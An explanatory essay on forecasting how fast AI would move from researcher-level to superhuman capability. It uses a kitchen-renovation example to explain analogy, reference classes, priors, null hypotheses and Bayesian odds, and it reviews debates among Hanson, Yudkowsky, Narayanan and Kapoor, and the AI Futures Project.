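# Forecasting unprecedented technologies when no analogy is assumed to apply

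## The two claims and the terms they use

Technological forecasting means predicting when a technology will arrive, how fast things will change once it does, and where the change will lead. Most forecasts begin with the past. For example, someone who wants to know how long a new vaccine will take looks up how long earlier vaccines took. This is harder when the technology has no obvious predecessor. The standard example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

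Some forecasters hold that a new kind of intelligence would be so unlike anything before it that nobody should assume past experience applies. This is a *no-analogy default*, which means that past experience does not count until someone shows that it does. These forecasters mostly use it to answer objections. If a sceptic argues that AI will improve gradually because most technologies did, they reply that AI is different.

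Their opponents reply that this answer rules out too much. People who expect a sudden change also argue from history, for instance from the atomic bomb or from how quickly humans came to dominate other animals. If every comparison is ruled out, those arguments are too, and history no longer gives us reason to expect a fast change rather than a slow one. We will call this the *symmetry reply*.

The dispute is easier to follow with a concrete question, such as how long it will take to get from the first AI that can do all the work of AI researchers to AI far more capable than any person. We call this time T.

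### The vocabulary, by way of a kitchen

Suppose a couple want to know how long their kitchen renovation will take. Their builder renovated a kitchen of the same size for their neighbours last year, and the work took five months. If the couple conclude that theirs will also take about five months, they are using an *analogy*, which is an inference that a new case will behave like a past one because the two are alike in stated respects. How good the inference is depends on whether those respects affect the outcome, as the choice of builder probably does here, unlike the choice of wallpaper.

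Scientists reason this way too. The encyclopedia entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes physicists who thought of atoms as something like tuning forks, and so searched the lines in the spectrum of light for the frequency patterns of a vibrating fork. The comparison guided and narrowed their search.

Now suppose the builder has finished forty kitchens and kept records. Those forty are a *reference class*, a set of past cases the couple can use to estimate the chance of an outcome in their own case from how often it happened before. If thirty of the forty ran at least a month late, the *base rate* of running that late is 75%.

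Using forty kitchens instead of one neighbour as the comparison leaves less freedom to pick a convenient case. Barnett (2024) objects to that freedom in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, had relayed a comparison between training an AI and raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why the animal should be a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever. He argues that anyone who wants a base rate should search for all the relevant examples, including those that don't fit the analogy.

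Someone still has to decide which examples are relevant, because the records don't determine this. If nine of the forty kitchens were in old houses, and eight of those nine ran late, a couple with an old house could use either the 75% base rate for all forty kitchens or the 89% rate for the nine in old houses.

A forecast that starts from the forty kitchens and ignores the details of this one takes the *outside view*. To take the *inside view*, the couple work from the details, listing the jobs (two weeks to strip the room, three for pipes and wiring, and so on) and adding up the times. An inside view can include a fact that no record contains, such as that the cabinets are already in the garage, but it usually leaves out the delays nobody thought of.

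The remaining term is *prior*, the probability someone gives to a claim before counting the evidence under discussion. The couple's prior for a late kitchen might be the base rate, 75%. Suppose the builder then reaches the halfway mark on schedule, and the records show that ten of the thirty late jobs had also been on schedule at halfway, along with nine of the ten punctual ones. Ten of those nineteen jobs finished late, so the couple should lower their estimate from 75% to about 53%.

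Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects reference classes for the risk of catastrophe from superhuman AI while granting that such AI is in a real sense unprecedented. These positions are compatible because a forecaster can start from an imperfect comparison and then adjust for how the new case differs.

### Takeoff, and what T measures

*Takeoff* is the transition from AI at about human level to AI far beyond it. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a blog essay for general readers, explains why some people expect it to be fast. A coding assistant lets programmers finish a little sooner, so it does perhaps 1% of the work of making the next AI. A better system might do 5% or 50%, and an AGI, by definition, could do all of it. AI also works faster than people do, and a company can start millions of copies more cheaply than it can train millions of employees.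 Each improvement therefore shortens the wait for the next one, but by how much is disputed.

Here, takeoff is fast if T is short and slow if T is long. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, warns in its textbook that a slow takeoff would not be slow by ordinary standards. It also distinguishes speed from continuity. Progress can be very rapid and still follow a smooth, predictable curve, or it can be slow for decades and then jump. Showing that progress will be smooth therefore does not show that T will be long.

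People have argued about takeoff for years, most famously the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008. The AI researcher Paul Christiano later became the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff, but he still gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. A careful answer about T similarly spreads probability over weeks, years and decades.

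T starts when AI can do *all* the work of AI researchers. Starting it when AI can do half the work would give a longer interval for the same course of events, so two people can appear to disagree about speed when they have only chosen different starting points. The end point is vaguer because there is no agreed measure of "far more capable than any person". T may also have no value, because governments or companies could stop the process partway, or it could stall.

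T concerns only how fast change runs after a technology arrives. A person might also want to predict when it will arrive or where the change will lead, just as the couple with the kitchen could ask when the builder will start or whether they will like the result. The answers to these questions are largely independent. One forecaster might expect AI to match AI researchers in 2028 and another in 2045, while both put T at six months. Those forecasts would still leave open whether people will be glad of the outcome.

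Past cases may also help more with some of these questions than with others. One reader of *But AI is Different*, an anonymous essay attacking the no-analogy default, thought the history of other technologies was a pretty good guide to how AI will spread through the economy, but a poor guide to whether it will automate all human mental work. Electricity and television didn't do that, but nobody could have described how they might, whereas people can describe how AI might. This seems right, and it means that asking whether history applies is too coarse, since history might apply to the spread of AI but not to T.

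### An argument about past experience

Both positions appear in an exchange on the forum LessWrong. It began with Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a post for AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for what they imply about AI. Korzekwa listed four regularities:

- The first version of a technology is almost always of little practical use.
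- Improvement after that is quick.
- Lesser-known advances usually come shortly before the famous one.
- Experts disagree about what will work right up until it does.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, for example, failed after three weeks, and the first laser made a spot too dim to photograph for publication. Korzekwa thought there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the four was mostly wrong.

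An anonymous commenter objected that history teaches people only "to not learn lessons from it", and thought this particularly true of something as unprecedented as AGI. When another participant called this a pretty wild claim, the commenter explained, "We don't have past experience of developing AGI."

The reason is true if taken literally, but it proves too much. Nobody in 1959 had experience of developing a laser, and our couple have no experience of renovating this particular kitchen. The commenter accepted the general point, saying that a lack of experience comes with every new technology. But whether people have experience of something depends on how they describe it. Nobody has built an AGI, but people have made existing software larger and watched what happened, automated parts of research, and introduced many devices that worked on a new principle. The disagreement is over which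 of these descriptions captures whatever determines T.

One of the commenter's two better arguments was about stable conditions. The commenter would have been much more willing to project the past forward for cycles in farming societies, where circumstances stayed the same for millennia. This is a sensible test, because a past frequency is informative only while its causes persist.

The other was that whoever draws the comparison can get almost any answer by cherry-picking the technology, the period and the measure. Early atomic bombs were comparable to conventional ones in explosive yield per dollar, but about a million times better in energy per kilogram. Korzekwa counted the telegraph cable as a feeble first attempt, but by the commenter's reckoning it cut the delay in transatlantic messages more than ten-million-fold on the day it was switched on.

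Korzekwa's answer on the bomb shows how a comparison can still be useful despite this criticism. The laser's physical advantage over older lamps was at least as large as the bomb's over older explosives, yet the first laser, unlike the first bombs, was nearly useless. Korzekwa attributed the difference to the cost of trying again. Laser builders could make a bad one and improve it, but the uranium for a single bomb cost about a billion dollars, so the designers had a strong reason to get it right the first time. Korzekwa kept the bomb among the relevant cases rather than explaining it away as an exception, and said it should make people *more* worried about AGI.

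This is an argument from history towards alarm, the kind the symmetry reply is about. Hanson makes another. As quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he extends past trends in economic growth and expects a transition sometime in the next few centuries, lasting roughly a decade. After it, the world economy may double every few months instead of every fifteen years, as it does now. A forecaster who adopts the no-analogy default to exclude the gradual precedents must also exclude Hanson's trend and Korzekwa's example of the bomb.

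The anonymous commenter did not try to keep them. In a last comment, they argued that a slow takeoff and a sudden one would both fit the supposed pattern, because after the event someone could always draw a curve on which each step was a modest improvement over the last. If that is right, the pattern is not evidence that T will be either long or short.

### Three things "the past doesn't apply" can mean

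Much of the trouble comes from treating three different statements as one. Suppose the couple's builder plans to use robots no one has used on a kitchen before, and someone says the forty old jobs don't apply.

This could be a rule of method that the forty jobs should stay out of the calculation until someone shows they are relevant. It could be a claim about the world, that the robots will take a different amount of time from the human crews. Or it could be an admission that the speaker has no idea how long the robots will take.

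Only the claim about the world predicts anything. A couple who follow the rule of method have decided which papers to leave in the drawer, and they still need some other source for an estimate. The confession of ignorance does not favour two weeks over two years. (Whether ignorance nonetheless fixes some probabilities is an old question, on which the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes both wrote.)

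Even the claim about the world predicts less than it seems to. If the forty jobs took between three and nine months, "different" means less than three months or more than nine. To conclude "less than three", the speaker needs another premise, perhaps that robots work through the night. The speaker also needs the old records to define "different". The same holds for T. Someone who says that takeoff will be faster than earlier technological transitions is already using those transitions as a baseline, and needs a separate reason to think it will be faster.

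In debate, people shift from one meaning to another, as in "Nobody has ever built an AGI, so the old trends don't apply, so takeoff will be sudden." This moves from ignorance to a rule of method to a prediction that neither supports. *But AI is Different* makes a related objection: whatever precedent a sceptic brings up, the believer can imagine a future system powerful enough to break the comparison, so no evidence counts against the premise. That objection would be fair against someone who never says what the difference is, but it is weaker against someone who names a mechanism, because others can check it.

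A commenter who said it was an autonomous AI agent called Luci replied to that essay with the most general form of the symmetry reply. Luci argued that putting an unprecedented system into a reference class is as hard to justify as taking it out of one, so the confident sceptic makes the same mistake as the confident believer. Luci also argued that wide uncertainty is a reason for caution when there is far more to lose on one side than on the other. That may be right, but it is advice about what to do while T is unknown and does not estimate T.

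### Whether anything is left once comparisons go

The symmetry reply rules out arguments based on history. It supports the conclusion that there is "no ground left for saying anything" only if every forecast depends on a comparison, which many people who dislike analogies deny. Barnett wants detailed models and specific arguments instead of analogies. The anonymous commenter wanted to use physics, and said that people could have predicted how significant nuclear weapons would be from early measurements of the masses of uranium and the atoms it splits into, but not from the improvement rate of conventional explosives.

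In a January 2024 reply to Barnett, David Manheim doubted that there is an alternative to analogy. Barnett had described his own expectations as a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. Manheim objected that this extrapolation rested on unstated intuitions rather than a worked-out model, and called it "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". He thought an explicit analogy at least lets everyone see the argument.

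Manheim is right about extrapolation. Extending a trend assumes that next year will resemble the last few, which is itself a comparison. But a model can rely on past experience of the parts without comparing the whole to anything earlier. When the couple add up the weeks for pipes, wiring and tiles, they use what people know about each of these, and they can do so for a kitchen unlike any other. Similarly, no one had seen an atomic bomb when physicists did the uranium calculation, but they had weighed atoms, and they trusted the law connecting mass and energy because it had held wherever they had tested it.

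For T, the parts would include how much a given amount of extra research improves AI software, and how long one cycle from better AI to better AI research and back takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the length of this cycle, called the generation time, as neglected and pivotal to how explosive the growth can be.

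## Deciding which assumption has to be disproved

Evidence about T will be thin whatever method a forecaster uses, so the forecast depends heavily on what they assume at the start. People in this dispute often appeal to a *null hypothesis*, the assumption someone keeps until there is evidence against it. Each side wants its own view to be the null hypothesis, because the other side then has to disprove it.

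### Fisher's cups of tea

The statistician Ronald Fisher explained the idea in 1935 with the example of a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. She gets eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and has to pick the four with the milk in first. The null hypothesis is that she is guessing. Only one of the 70 ways to choose four cups from eight is right, so a guesser has a 1 in 70 chance (about 1.4%) of a perfect score. If she gets all the cups right, most people would stop believing that she was guessing.

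This works because, if she is guessing, every score has a definite probability. Fisher noted that the opposite claim, that she has some ability, can't be the null hypothesis because it is inexact. She might be right nine times in ten or only slightly more often than a guesser, and until someone specifies how often, no score would count against the claim.

A test can also fail to reject a null hypothesis because the test is too weak. Suppose there are only four cups, two of each kind. A guesser would get a perfect score one time in six, but scientists usually want a result that chance would produce less than one time in twenty. Even a woman who never made a mistake couldn't pass, so failing would not show that she was guessing.

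"Past experience does not apply" is inexact in the same way as "she has some ability" in Fisher's tea-tasting experiment. It gives no probability that T will be under a year or over twenty, so no value of T would count against it. Nobody has observed a takeoff either, so the no-analogy default has not been tested, and the lack of a refutation is not evidence for it.

"T will be at least ten years" is a better null hypothesis because it could be disproved, but that doesn't make it true. Someone who argues that T will be long because nobody has shown it to be short is making the same mistake as the experimenter with four cups, which is to treat a lack of disproof as proof.

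### Expecting trends to continue

The most common default is that trends will continue, and the best argument for it is its track record. In the discussion of taw's LessWrong post *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable* (2010), another member, Larks, described some past alarms. People feared running out of coal in the 1890s and food in the 1960s, and the details seemed to support their fears. Anyone who had ignored those details and looked at other twenty-year periods since 1800 would have correctly predicted that the economy would keep growing at 2–3% a year.

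Yudkowsky suspected that Larks had picked cases in which things turned out as before, and asked what the same method would have predicted about nuclear weapons, powered flight or the internet. Larks answered that even these had not changed the larger trends. Aeroplanes, for instance, did not raise the growth rate of the economy. This is a fair point about growth, but someone who used the method only to forecast GDP would not have foreseen the atomic bomb.

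It is also unclear which trend is supposed to continue. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares two. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, which makes a sudden acceleration look unlikely. Over the whole of history, though, growth has mostly sped up, and one projection of that longer trend gave explosive growth starting between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky presents this projection as evidence that a longer view removes much of the presumption against rapid change, not as a forecast.

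The choice of trend may determine the estimate of T. Someone who extends the last two centuries of economic growth will probably expect T to be long, while someone who extends the recent improvement in AI may expect it to be short. Both can say they are only assuming that trends continue.

### Treating AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a more specific default in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to have as large an effect as electricity did, and to take about as long to have it. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, reorganised the work, and changed how they hired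 and trained people.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will face the same kind of delay. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but this took over two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. The essay also cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI. Most of them used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

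This is a stronger use of history than extending a trend line, because it gives a reason for the pattern to hold. Organisations change slowly, and they will still do so when AI is better.

But most of the argument is about how long AI's effects on society will take, not about T, so Narayanan and Kapoor say it holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. They are more tentative about the methods themselves. They cite a study of over a billion citations which found that new ideas struggle more to break through in fields that publish more papers, and they expect AI to take over AI research gradually. They also doubt that T has a meaningful end point, because they compare AI with people who use AI, and think "superintelligence" as usually described is incoherent.

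The AI Futures Project, which wrote the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious institutions. Hospitals are slow to install official prediction tools, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. During a takeoff, the users who matter most would be the AI companies, which face little regulation and know how to use AI.

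That seems right, and it makes electrification a poor guide to T, because an AI company that wants its own model to do research does not have to wait for anyone to rebuild a factory.

The AI Futures Project is less convincing on self-driving cars. It argues that because teenagers learn to drive in a few months, the two decades spent on self-driving cars must reflect how much data current systems need, rather than a limit set by the world. The comparison shows that faster learning is possible, but not that AI researchers, human or artificial, would find out how to achieve it in months. The two sides hardly disagree on continuity, since the AI Futures Project also expects progress without jumps, though very fast.

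Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that self-improving AI would not become superintelligent, because a better technical design can't remove the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. Obstacles to building, such as a chip shortage or a slow experiment, would make T longer, but obstacles to deployment, such as a hospital refusing to buy the finished system, would not.

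The same guide makes the default hard to test. It describes the core of the view as a causal picture that seems almost tautological to people who share it. It also says that a disappointing new model shouldn't draw anyone towards the view, and that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't put anyone off. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan had described a fairly near future in which chief executives could hand most or all of their big decisions to AI. It is hard to say what would count as abnormal if that future is normal.

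However, they have made some predictions that could fail. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If it did both, that would count against their claim that there is little room to improve on human ability, and so against their doubts about the end point of T.

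### The odds against any particular century

Some people are doubtful because they would find it odd if the decisive century, out of all past and future centuries, were their own. This doubt has little to do with technology. Karnofsky had felt it himself and tried to quantify it.

Humans have existed for 50,000 to 5 million years (500 to 50,000 centuries), depending on what counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all. Only one can be the most important, so the prior for any given century is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the prior falls below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky put the probability that this century is the most important at 15–30%.

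Karnofsky argues that this is not an average century. If people have billions of years ahead of them, everyone now alive is among the earliest humans, and an early century is more likely to be decisive. Most past centuries also had tiny populations and little technological progress. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and it has already produced computers and begun exploring the solar system. He therefore thinks it reasonable to give a 10% chance that people will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 10,000 years, which averages 1 in 1,000 per century.

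That still leaves a gap, which Karnofsky puts at about a hundredfold (dividing the figures gives 150 to 300). To narrow it, he adds that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and that it can't keep growing at its current rate for more than about 80 more centuries. Attempts to build AI also began less than a century ago, and Tom Davidson, in a report based on little more than the length and size of that effort, estimated a chance of about 20% that AGI would arrive by 2100. Karnofsky doesn't say how much each of these facts should multiply the prior, so he closes the rest of the gap by judgement rather than calculation. But he makes a good case that 1 in 100,000 is the wrong place to start.

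This prior is weak evidence about T, because a century in which AI can already do all the work of AI researchers is not a randomly chosen century.

Taw's post reaches a harsher default by counting beliefs instead of centuries. People have always believed that a new world, good or evil, was coming, and according to taw these beliefs have a "consistent 0% success rate". Taw put belief in a technological singularity in the same class, and so gave superhuman AI a very low probability.

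One commenter summed up the rule as "On average, nothing ever happens for the first time" and brought up the Wright brothers. The day before their first flight, powered aeroplanes had a success rate of 0%, as perpetual motion machines do today. We therefore can't use a 0% success rate to distinguish things that are about to happen for the first time from things that never will. Others in the discussion said that people had reason to think flight possible because birds fly, and that they reject perpetual motion because of what they know about physics, not because nobody has managed it yet.

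Another commenter defended taw, arguing that the slogan about first times leaves out all the occasions when someone predicted a marvel and nothing happened, and that the people who make such predictions are more often con artists than geniuses. This is a good reason for a low prior, but not for a prior of zero. Taw agreed that very unusual things happen but thought they were extremely difficult to predict, and gave the fall of the Soviet Union as an example. A commenter with friends in intelligence replied that everyone they knew there in the late 1980s had expected it to last ten years at most. Hanson asked whether anyone had documented this. After asking around, the commenter could report only two people who had made a firm prediction, one of them more or less after the fact.

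### Whether "AI is different" can be wrong

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky gave the best argument for setting past cases aside. Previous occasions predict very well how long Christmas shopping will take, because there are a dozen of them and the next one differs from them no more than they differ from each other. A forecaster looking twenty years ahead can choose among a hundred reference classes, and the choice determines the forecast. He calls the resulting exchange of rival classes "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*.

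In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 mailing list exchange, one participant proposed treating "unprecedented" as a reference class like any other, by collecting all the predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and checking how many came true and how long they took. The other participant objected that if a reference class isn't immediately obvious, you can't make one up and call the result an outside view. Even so, the proposal shows that past records can still be relevant to an event someone calls unprecedented, because other people have said the same about other events and were sometimes right.

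*But AI is Different* (2026) criticises the no-analogy default as irrefutable. In one example, a sceptic says that rulers have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, so people could control AI, and a believer answers that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien than any slave. In another, the sceptic says that AI research depends on computing power, which takes time to build, and the believer answers that a smarter system would find a way around the shortage. According to the essay, answers like these are why well-informed people with the same facts can put the risk from AI at 1% or at 50%.

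It also argues that prediction should be harder than explanation. People still disagree about what ended slavery and how much the internet added to GDP, even with full archives, so armchair reasoning about a system that doesn't exist yet should do worse. One reader replied that for some questions, such as how likely humans are to lose power to AI, there is no good alternative to conceptual argument. That may be true, but as the reader acknowledged, it is a reason to hold the conclusions loosely.

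A better answer would say what would count against the claim. The essay inadvertently suggests a test. It says that no firm fires its programmers to buy computing power, and takes this as a sign that AI is not yet improving itself. A believer who would treat such firings as evidence for a short T has to treat their absence as at least some evidence against it. How much depends on how early in the process the firings should start, which the believer would also have to specify.

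### What the starting odds do to the answer

With a prior and a piece of evidence, the disagreement reduces to a calculation. *Odds* compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so odds of 1:10 mean one chance for and ten against. New evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose an AI company reports a finding that would turn up in half of all cases where change is going to be fast and in 1 out of 200 where it is going to be slow, making it 100 times likelier if change is going to be fast. Someone who starts with odds of 1:1,000 that change will be fast expects 2 fast cases for every 2,000 slow ones. The finding would turn up in 1 of the fast cases and 10 of the slow ones, so the chance that change will be fast is now 1 in 11, or about 9%. Someone who starts at 1:10 expects 200 fast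 cases for every 2,000 slow ones. The finding would turn up in 100 of the fast cases and 10 of the slow ones, so for them the chance is now 100 in 110, or about 91%.

| Prior odds of fast change | Strength of the evidence | New odds | Probability of fast change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1,000 | 100 | 1:10 | about 9% |
| 1:10 | 100 | 10:1 | about 91% |

Neither person has made a mistake, and neither can persuade the other by citing the finding again. A second finding of the same strength would bring the doubter to 91%, but only if it were independent of the first, which another report on the same experiment would not be.

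This also gives "burden of proof" a definite meaning. Someone whose prior odds are 1:1,000 needs evidence about 1,000 times more likely under fast change than otherwise to reach even odds. Someone who takes taw's 0% literally can never be persuaded, because zero times anything is zero, and that prior is at least as irrefutable as any position *But AI is Different* criticizes. Someone who holds only that past experience doesn't apply can't do this calculation, because it requires estimating how likely the evidence is if T is short and if T is long, and anyone who makes those estimates is already forecasting.

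### Believing and acting

A person can consider an event very unlikely and still prepare for it. The blog post *Rock is Strong* discusses Scott Alexander's example of a security guard in a building that burglars visit perhaps once every decade or two. A guard who assumes every noise is the wind will be right almost every time, but he is useless to the owner because he would ignore a burglar too.

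Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has argued about this with the economist Tyler Cowen. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), Cowen wrote that nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels had any real idea what they would bring, and that nobody can foresee the results of AI. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which holds that every specific scenario, including human extinction, is pretty unlikely. He also thought that people get more pessimistic the longer they argue about an open future, because they can easily describe destruction but struggle to see how a complicated world will hold together. He concluded that "we should take the plunge".

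*MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander's reply, criticizes the inference from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". Alexander imagines a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody has a base rate for that, and the lack of one wouldn't reassure anyone. It wouldn't help to list a hundred things the aliens might want and conclude that the chance of their killing everyone is 1%, because the scenarios are not equally likely and a cleverer person could always list more.

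Alexander also objects to treating safety as the null hypothesis. Early in the coronavirus outbreak, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people. When asked for evidence that it didn't, they said they needed none, because that was the null hypothesis. But nobody had yet done a study to test it.

Alexander is right about what to believe. Cowen also applies his agnosticism unevenly, since he says that no one can foresee how AI will turn out but expects, in the same essay, that the good will considerably outweigh the bad. *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk*, a LessWrong post, adds that a technology's immediate dangers can be known even if its long-run effects cannot. An engineer who doesn't know what nuclear power will do to civilisation can still say that a reactor design might melt down.

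But Cowen has a separate argument about what to do, which Alexander's objections don't address. If someone asks whether you would board a plane without knowing if it could land, Cowen's answer is that staying on the ground isn't possible. He thinks the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so we can only choose between kinds of upheaval, and AI at least offers some benefits in return. This is a reasonable way to frame a decision, but it doesn't show that developing AI faster is better than developing it slower. That depends on how bad the possible outcomes are and how likely.

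In simple cases, a decision can be easier than the forecast behind it. If a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 50, it is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 2%. If the loss would happen with fast change and not otherwise, the people who put the chance of fast change at 9% and those who put it at 91% should both take the precaution.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations for AI. Insurers have records of car accidents, and poker players have an exact model of the deck, but Narayanan and Kapoor see no such records or model for AI catastrophe, so they regard the probabilities as personal guesses. It may even be unclear whether a policy would raise or lower the risk. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies, for example, might leave everyone relying on the same few models, with the same weaknesses. They prefer measures that would help regardless of whose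 view of AI is right, such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

The AI Futures Project answers that other serious risks are fairly similar. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%, and governments still have to plan for one. The project also quotes Cowen's column of 3 March 2020, which described two ways of thinking about COVID. "Growthers" extended the curve of cases. "Base-raters" thought the worst outcomes unlikely, even if they couldn't say exactly why, since most of the world doesn't change quickly most of the time. Cowen was unsure who was right but leaned towards the growthers. One pandemic doesn't prove that alarm is usually correct, as the AI Futures Project admits, but it does show how much harm waiting for certainty can do when something is growing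 fast.

The argument about action has since moved to what governments should do before anyone has proof. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), by Narayanan and Kapoor, describes the drawbacks of extraordinary measures. In a passage that the blogger Stephen Downes quotes, it says that such measures tend to restrict activity because of anticipated rather than actual harms, and that they bypass the normal processes of government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that waiting for definitive evidence may itself be risky. Because building the ability to govern powerful AI takes years, *Radical Optionality* proposes starting now, without assuming that anyone knows what such AI will be like.

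How much this matters depends on T. If T is twenty years, a government can wait for the first clear harms before setting up an agency to deal with them. If T is six months, an agency that takes three years to build has to exist before T begins.

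## Testing whether a past case applies to a new technology

Only some parts of history may bear on T, so a forecaster needs a way to identify them. Counting similarities, the obvious method, can mislead. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" they had inhabitants too.

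Reid's similarities are real, but he had no reason to believe that moons or rotation produce life. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives a more absurd example, from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among lines. Swans of the same colour often live in groups, but this is no evidence that lines of the same length do.

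### A test in four steps

John Maynard Keynes called the ways two cases are alike the *positive analogy* and the ways they differ the *negative analogy*. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), he also worried about features that all the past cases share and whose importance nobody knows. If the same electrician worked on all forty of a builder's past kitchens, a new client can't tell from the records how long a kitchen takes without that electrician. Similarly, every technological revolution so far has had human inventors, so we can't tell from the historical record how one would unfold without them.

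The philosopher Paul Bartha sets two conditions for a good analogy. In the old case, there must be a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome. There must also be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference to prevent it. Together with Keynes's two lists, this gives a usable test:

1. List the features that the old case and the new one share.
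2. List the known differences, and any features whose importance nobody knows.
3. Explain how the shared features produced the outcome in the old case.
4. Check whether any of the differences would stop them from producing it in the new one.

The neighbours' kitchen took five months mainly because the builder does all the work himself. If the couple's house is older, straightening its walls may add a few weeks, but that main reason still applies. It no longer applies if he has since hired a crew of six, however similar the kitchens are.

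The philosopher of science John Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that no general rule separates good analogies from bad ones, and that each inference needs its own fact to support it. Galileo, for example, saw points of light on the dark part of the moon that grew until they joined the advancing sunlight. Mountain tops on Earth catch the sunrise in the same way, so he inferred that the moon had mountains. According to Norton, Galileo hardly needed the comparison with Earth, since he could have thought of a face turning towards a lantern, where the tip of the nose lights up first. In Norton's view, the inference rested on the fact that the dark patches were shadows cast by straight rays of light, which also let Galileo calculate that the highest mountain was about four miles tall.

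Norton's approach is less helpful for T because nobody knows the relevant fact. Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, argues that particular facts and general criteria both have a role. This seems right, because a forecaster can use a checklist of criteria to work out which fact is missing, even though the checklist can't supply it.

A strong correlation can sometimes substitute for a known cause at the third step. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would also attract lightning. He had no theory connecting the twelve properties to this one, so he added, "Let the experiment be made." A forecaster who has only a correlation can't test it on a takeoff before one happens.

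The fourth step can also strengthen a comparison. Researchers have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which is some reason to think Mars could support simple life. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica. But cold makes life harder, so the microbes are better evidence for life on Mars then than for life there now.

An analogy can pass this test and still give the wrong answer. Nineteenth-century physicists expected light waves to need a medium, which they called the ether, because sound travels through air and ripples travel through water. They had good similarities and a plausible cause, but light doesn't need a medium.

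In every forecast, the old cases are in the past and the new one isn't. Keynes also considered this difference and thought it was irrelevant in itself, because a date doesn't cause anything. Someone who calls AI unprecedented therefore has to point to a difference besides its novelty, such as who does the research, and explain what that difference changes.

### The 2008 exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky

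Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about almost every step of such a test when they debated AI on a shared blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts and comments; "foom" means an AI rapidly improving itself. They agreed that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact and that long-term trends were only suggestive. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

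Hanson began with the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Six years later, Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals a working mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If any small group could pull far ahead by improving its own tools, this team seemed likely to. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

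Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting". He thought the important difference was how quickly and strongly a team's output increases its ability to produce more. Human brains gave people this advantage over other animals, but Engelbart's team did not have it over its rivals.

He also explained when he thought past cases were useful. If engineers can predict every part precisely, they can calculate how something new will behave, such as the path of the first moon rocket. If a task resembles many earlier ones, people predict better by assuming it will go as those did. But if the underlying causes have changed, he thought forecasters could only picture the new causes and draw rough conclusions where the arguments strongly favor one side. He called this the *weak inside view*.

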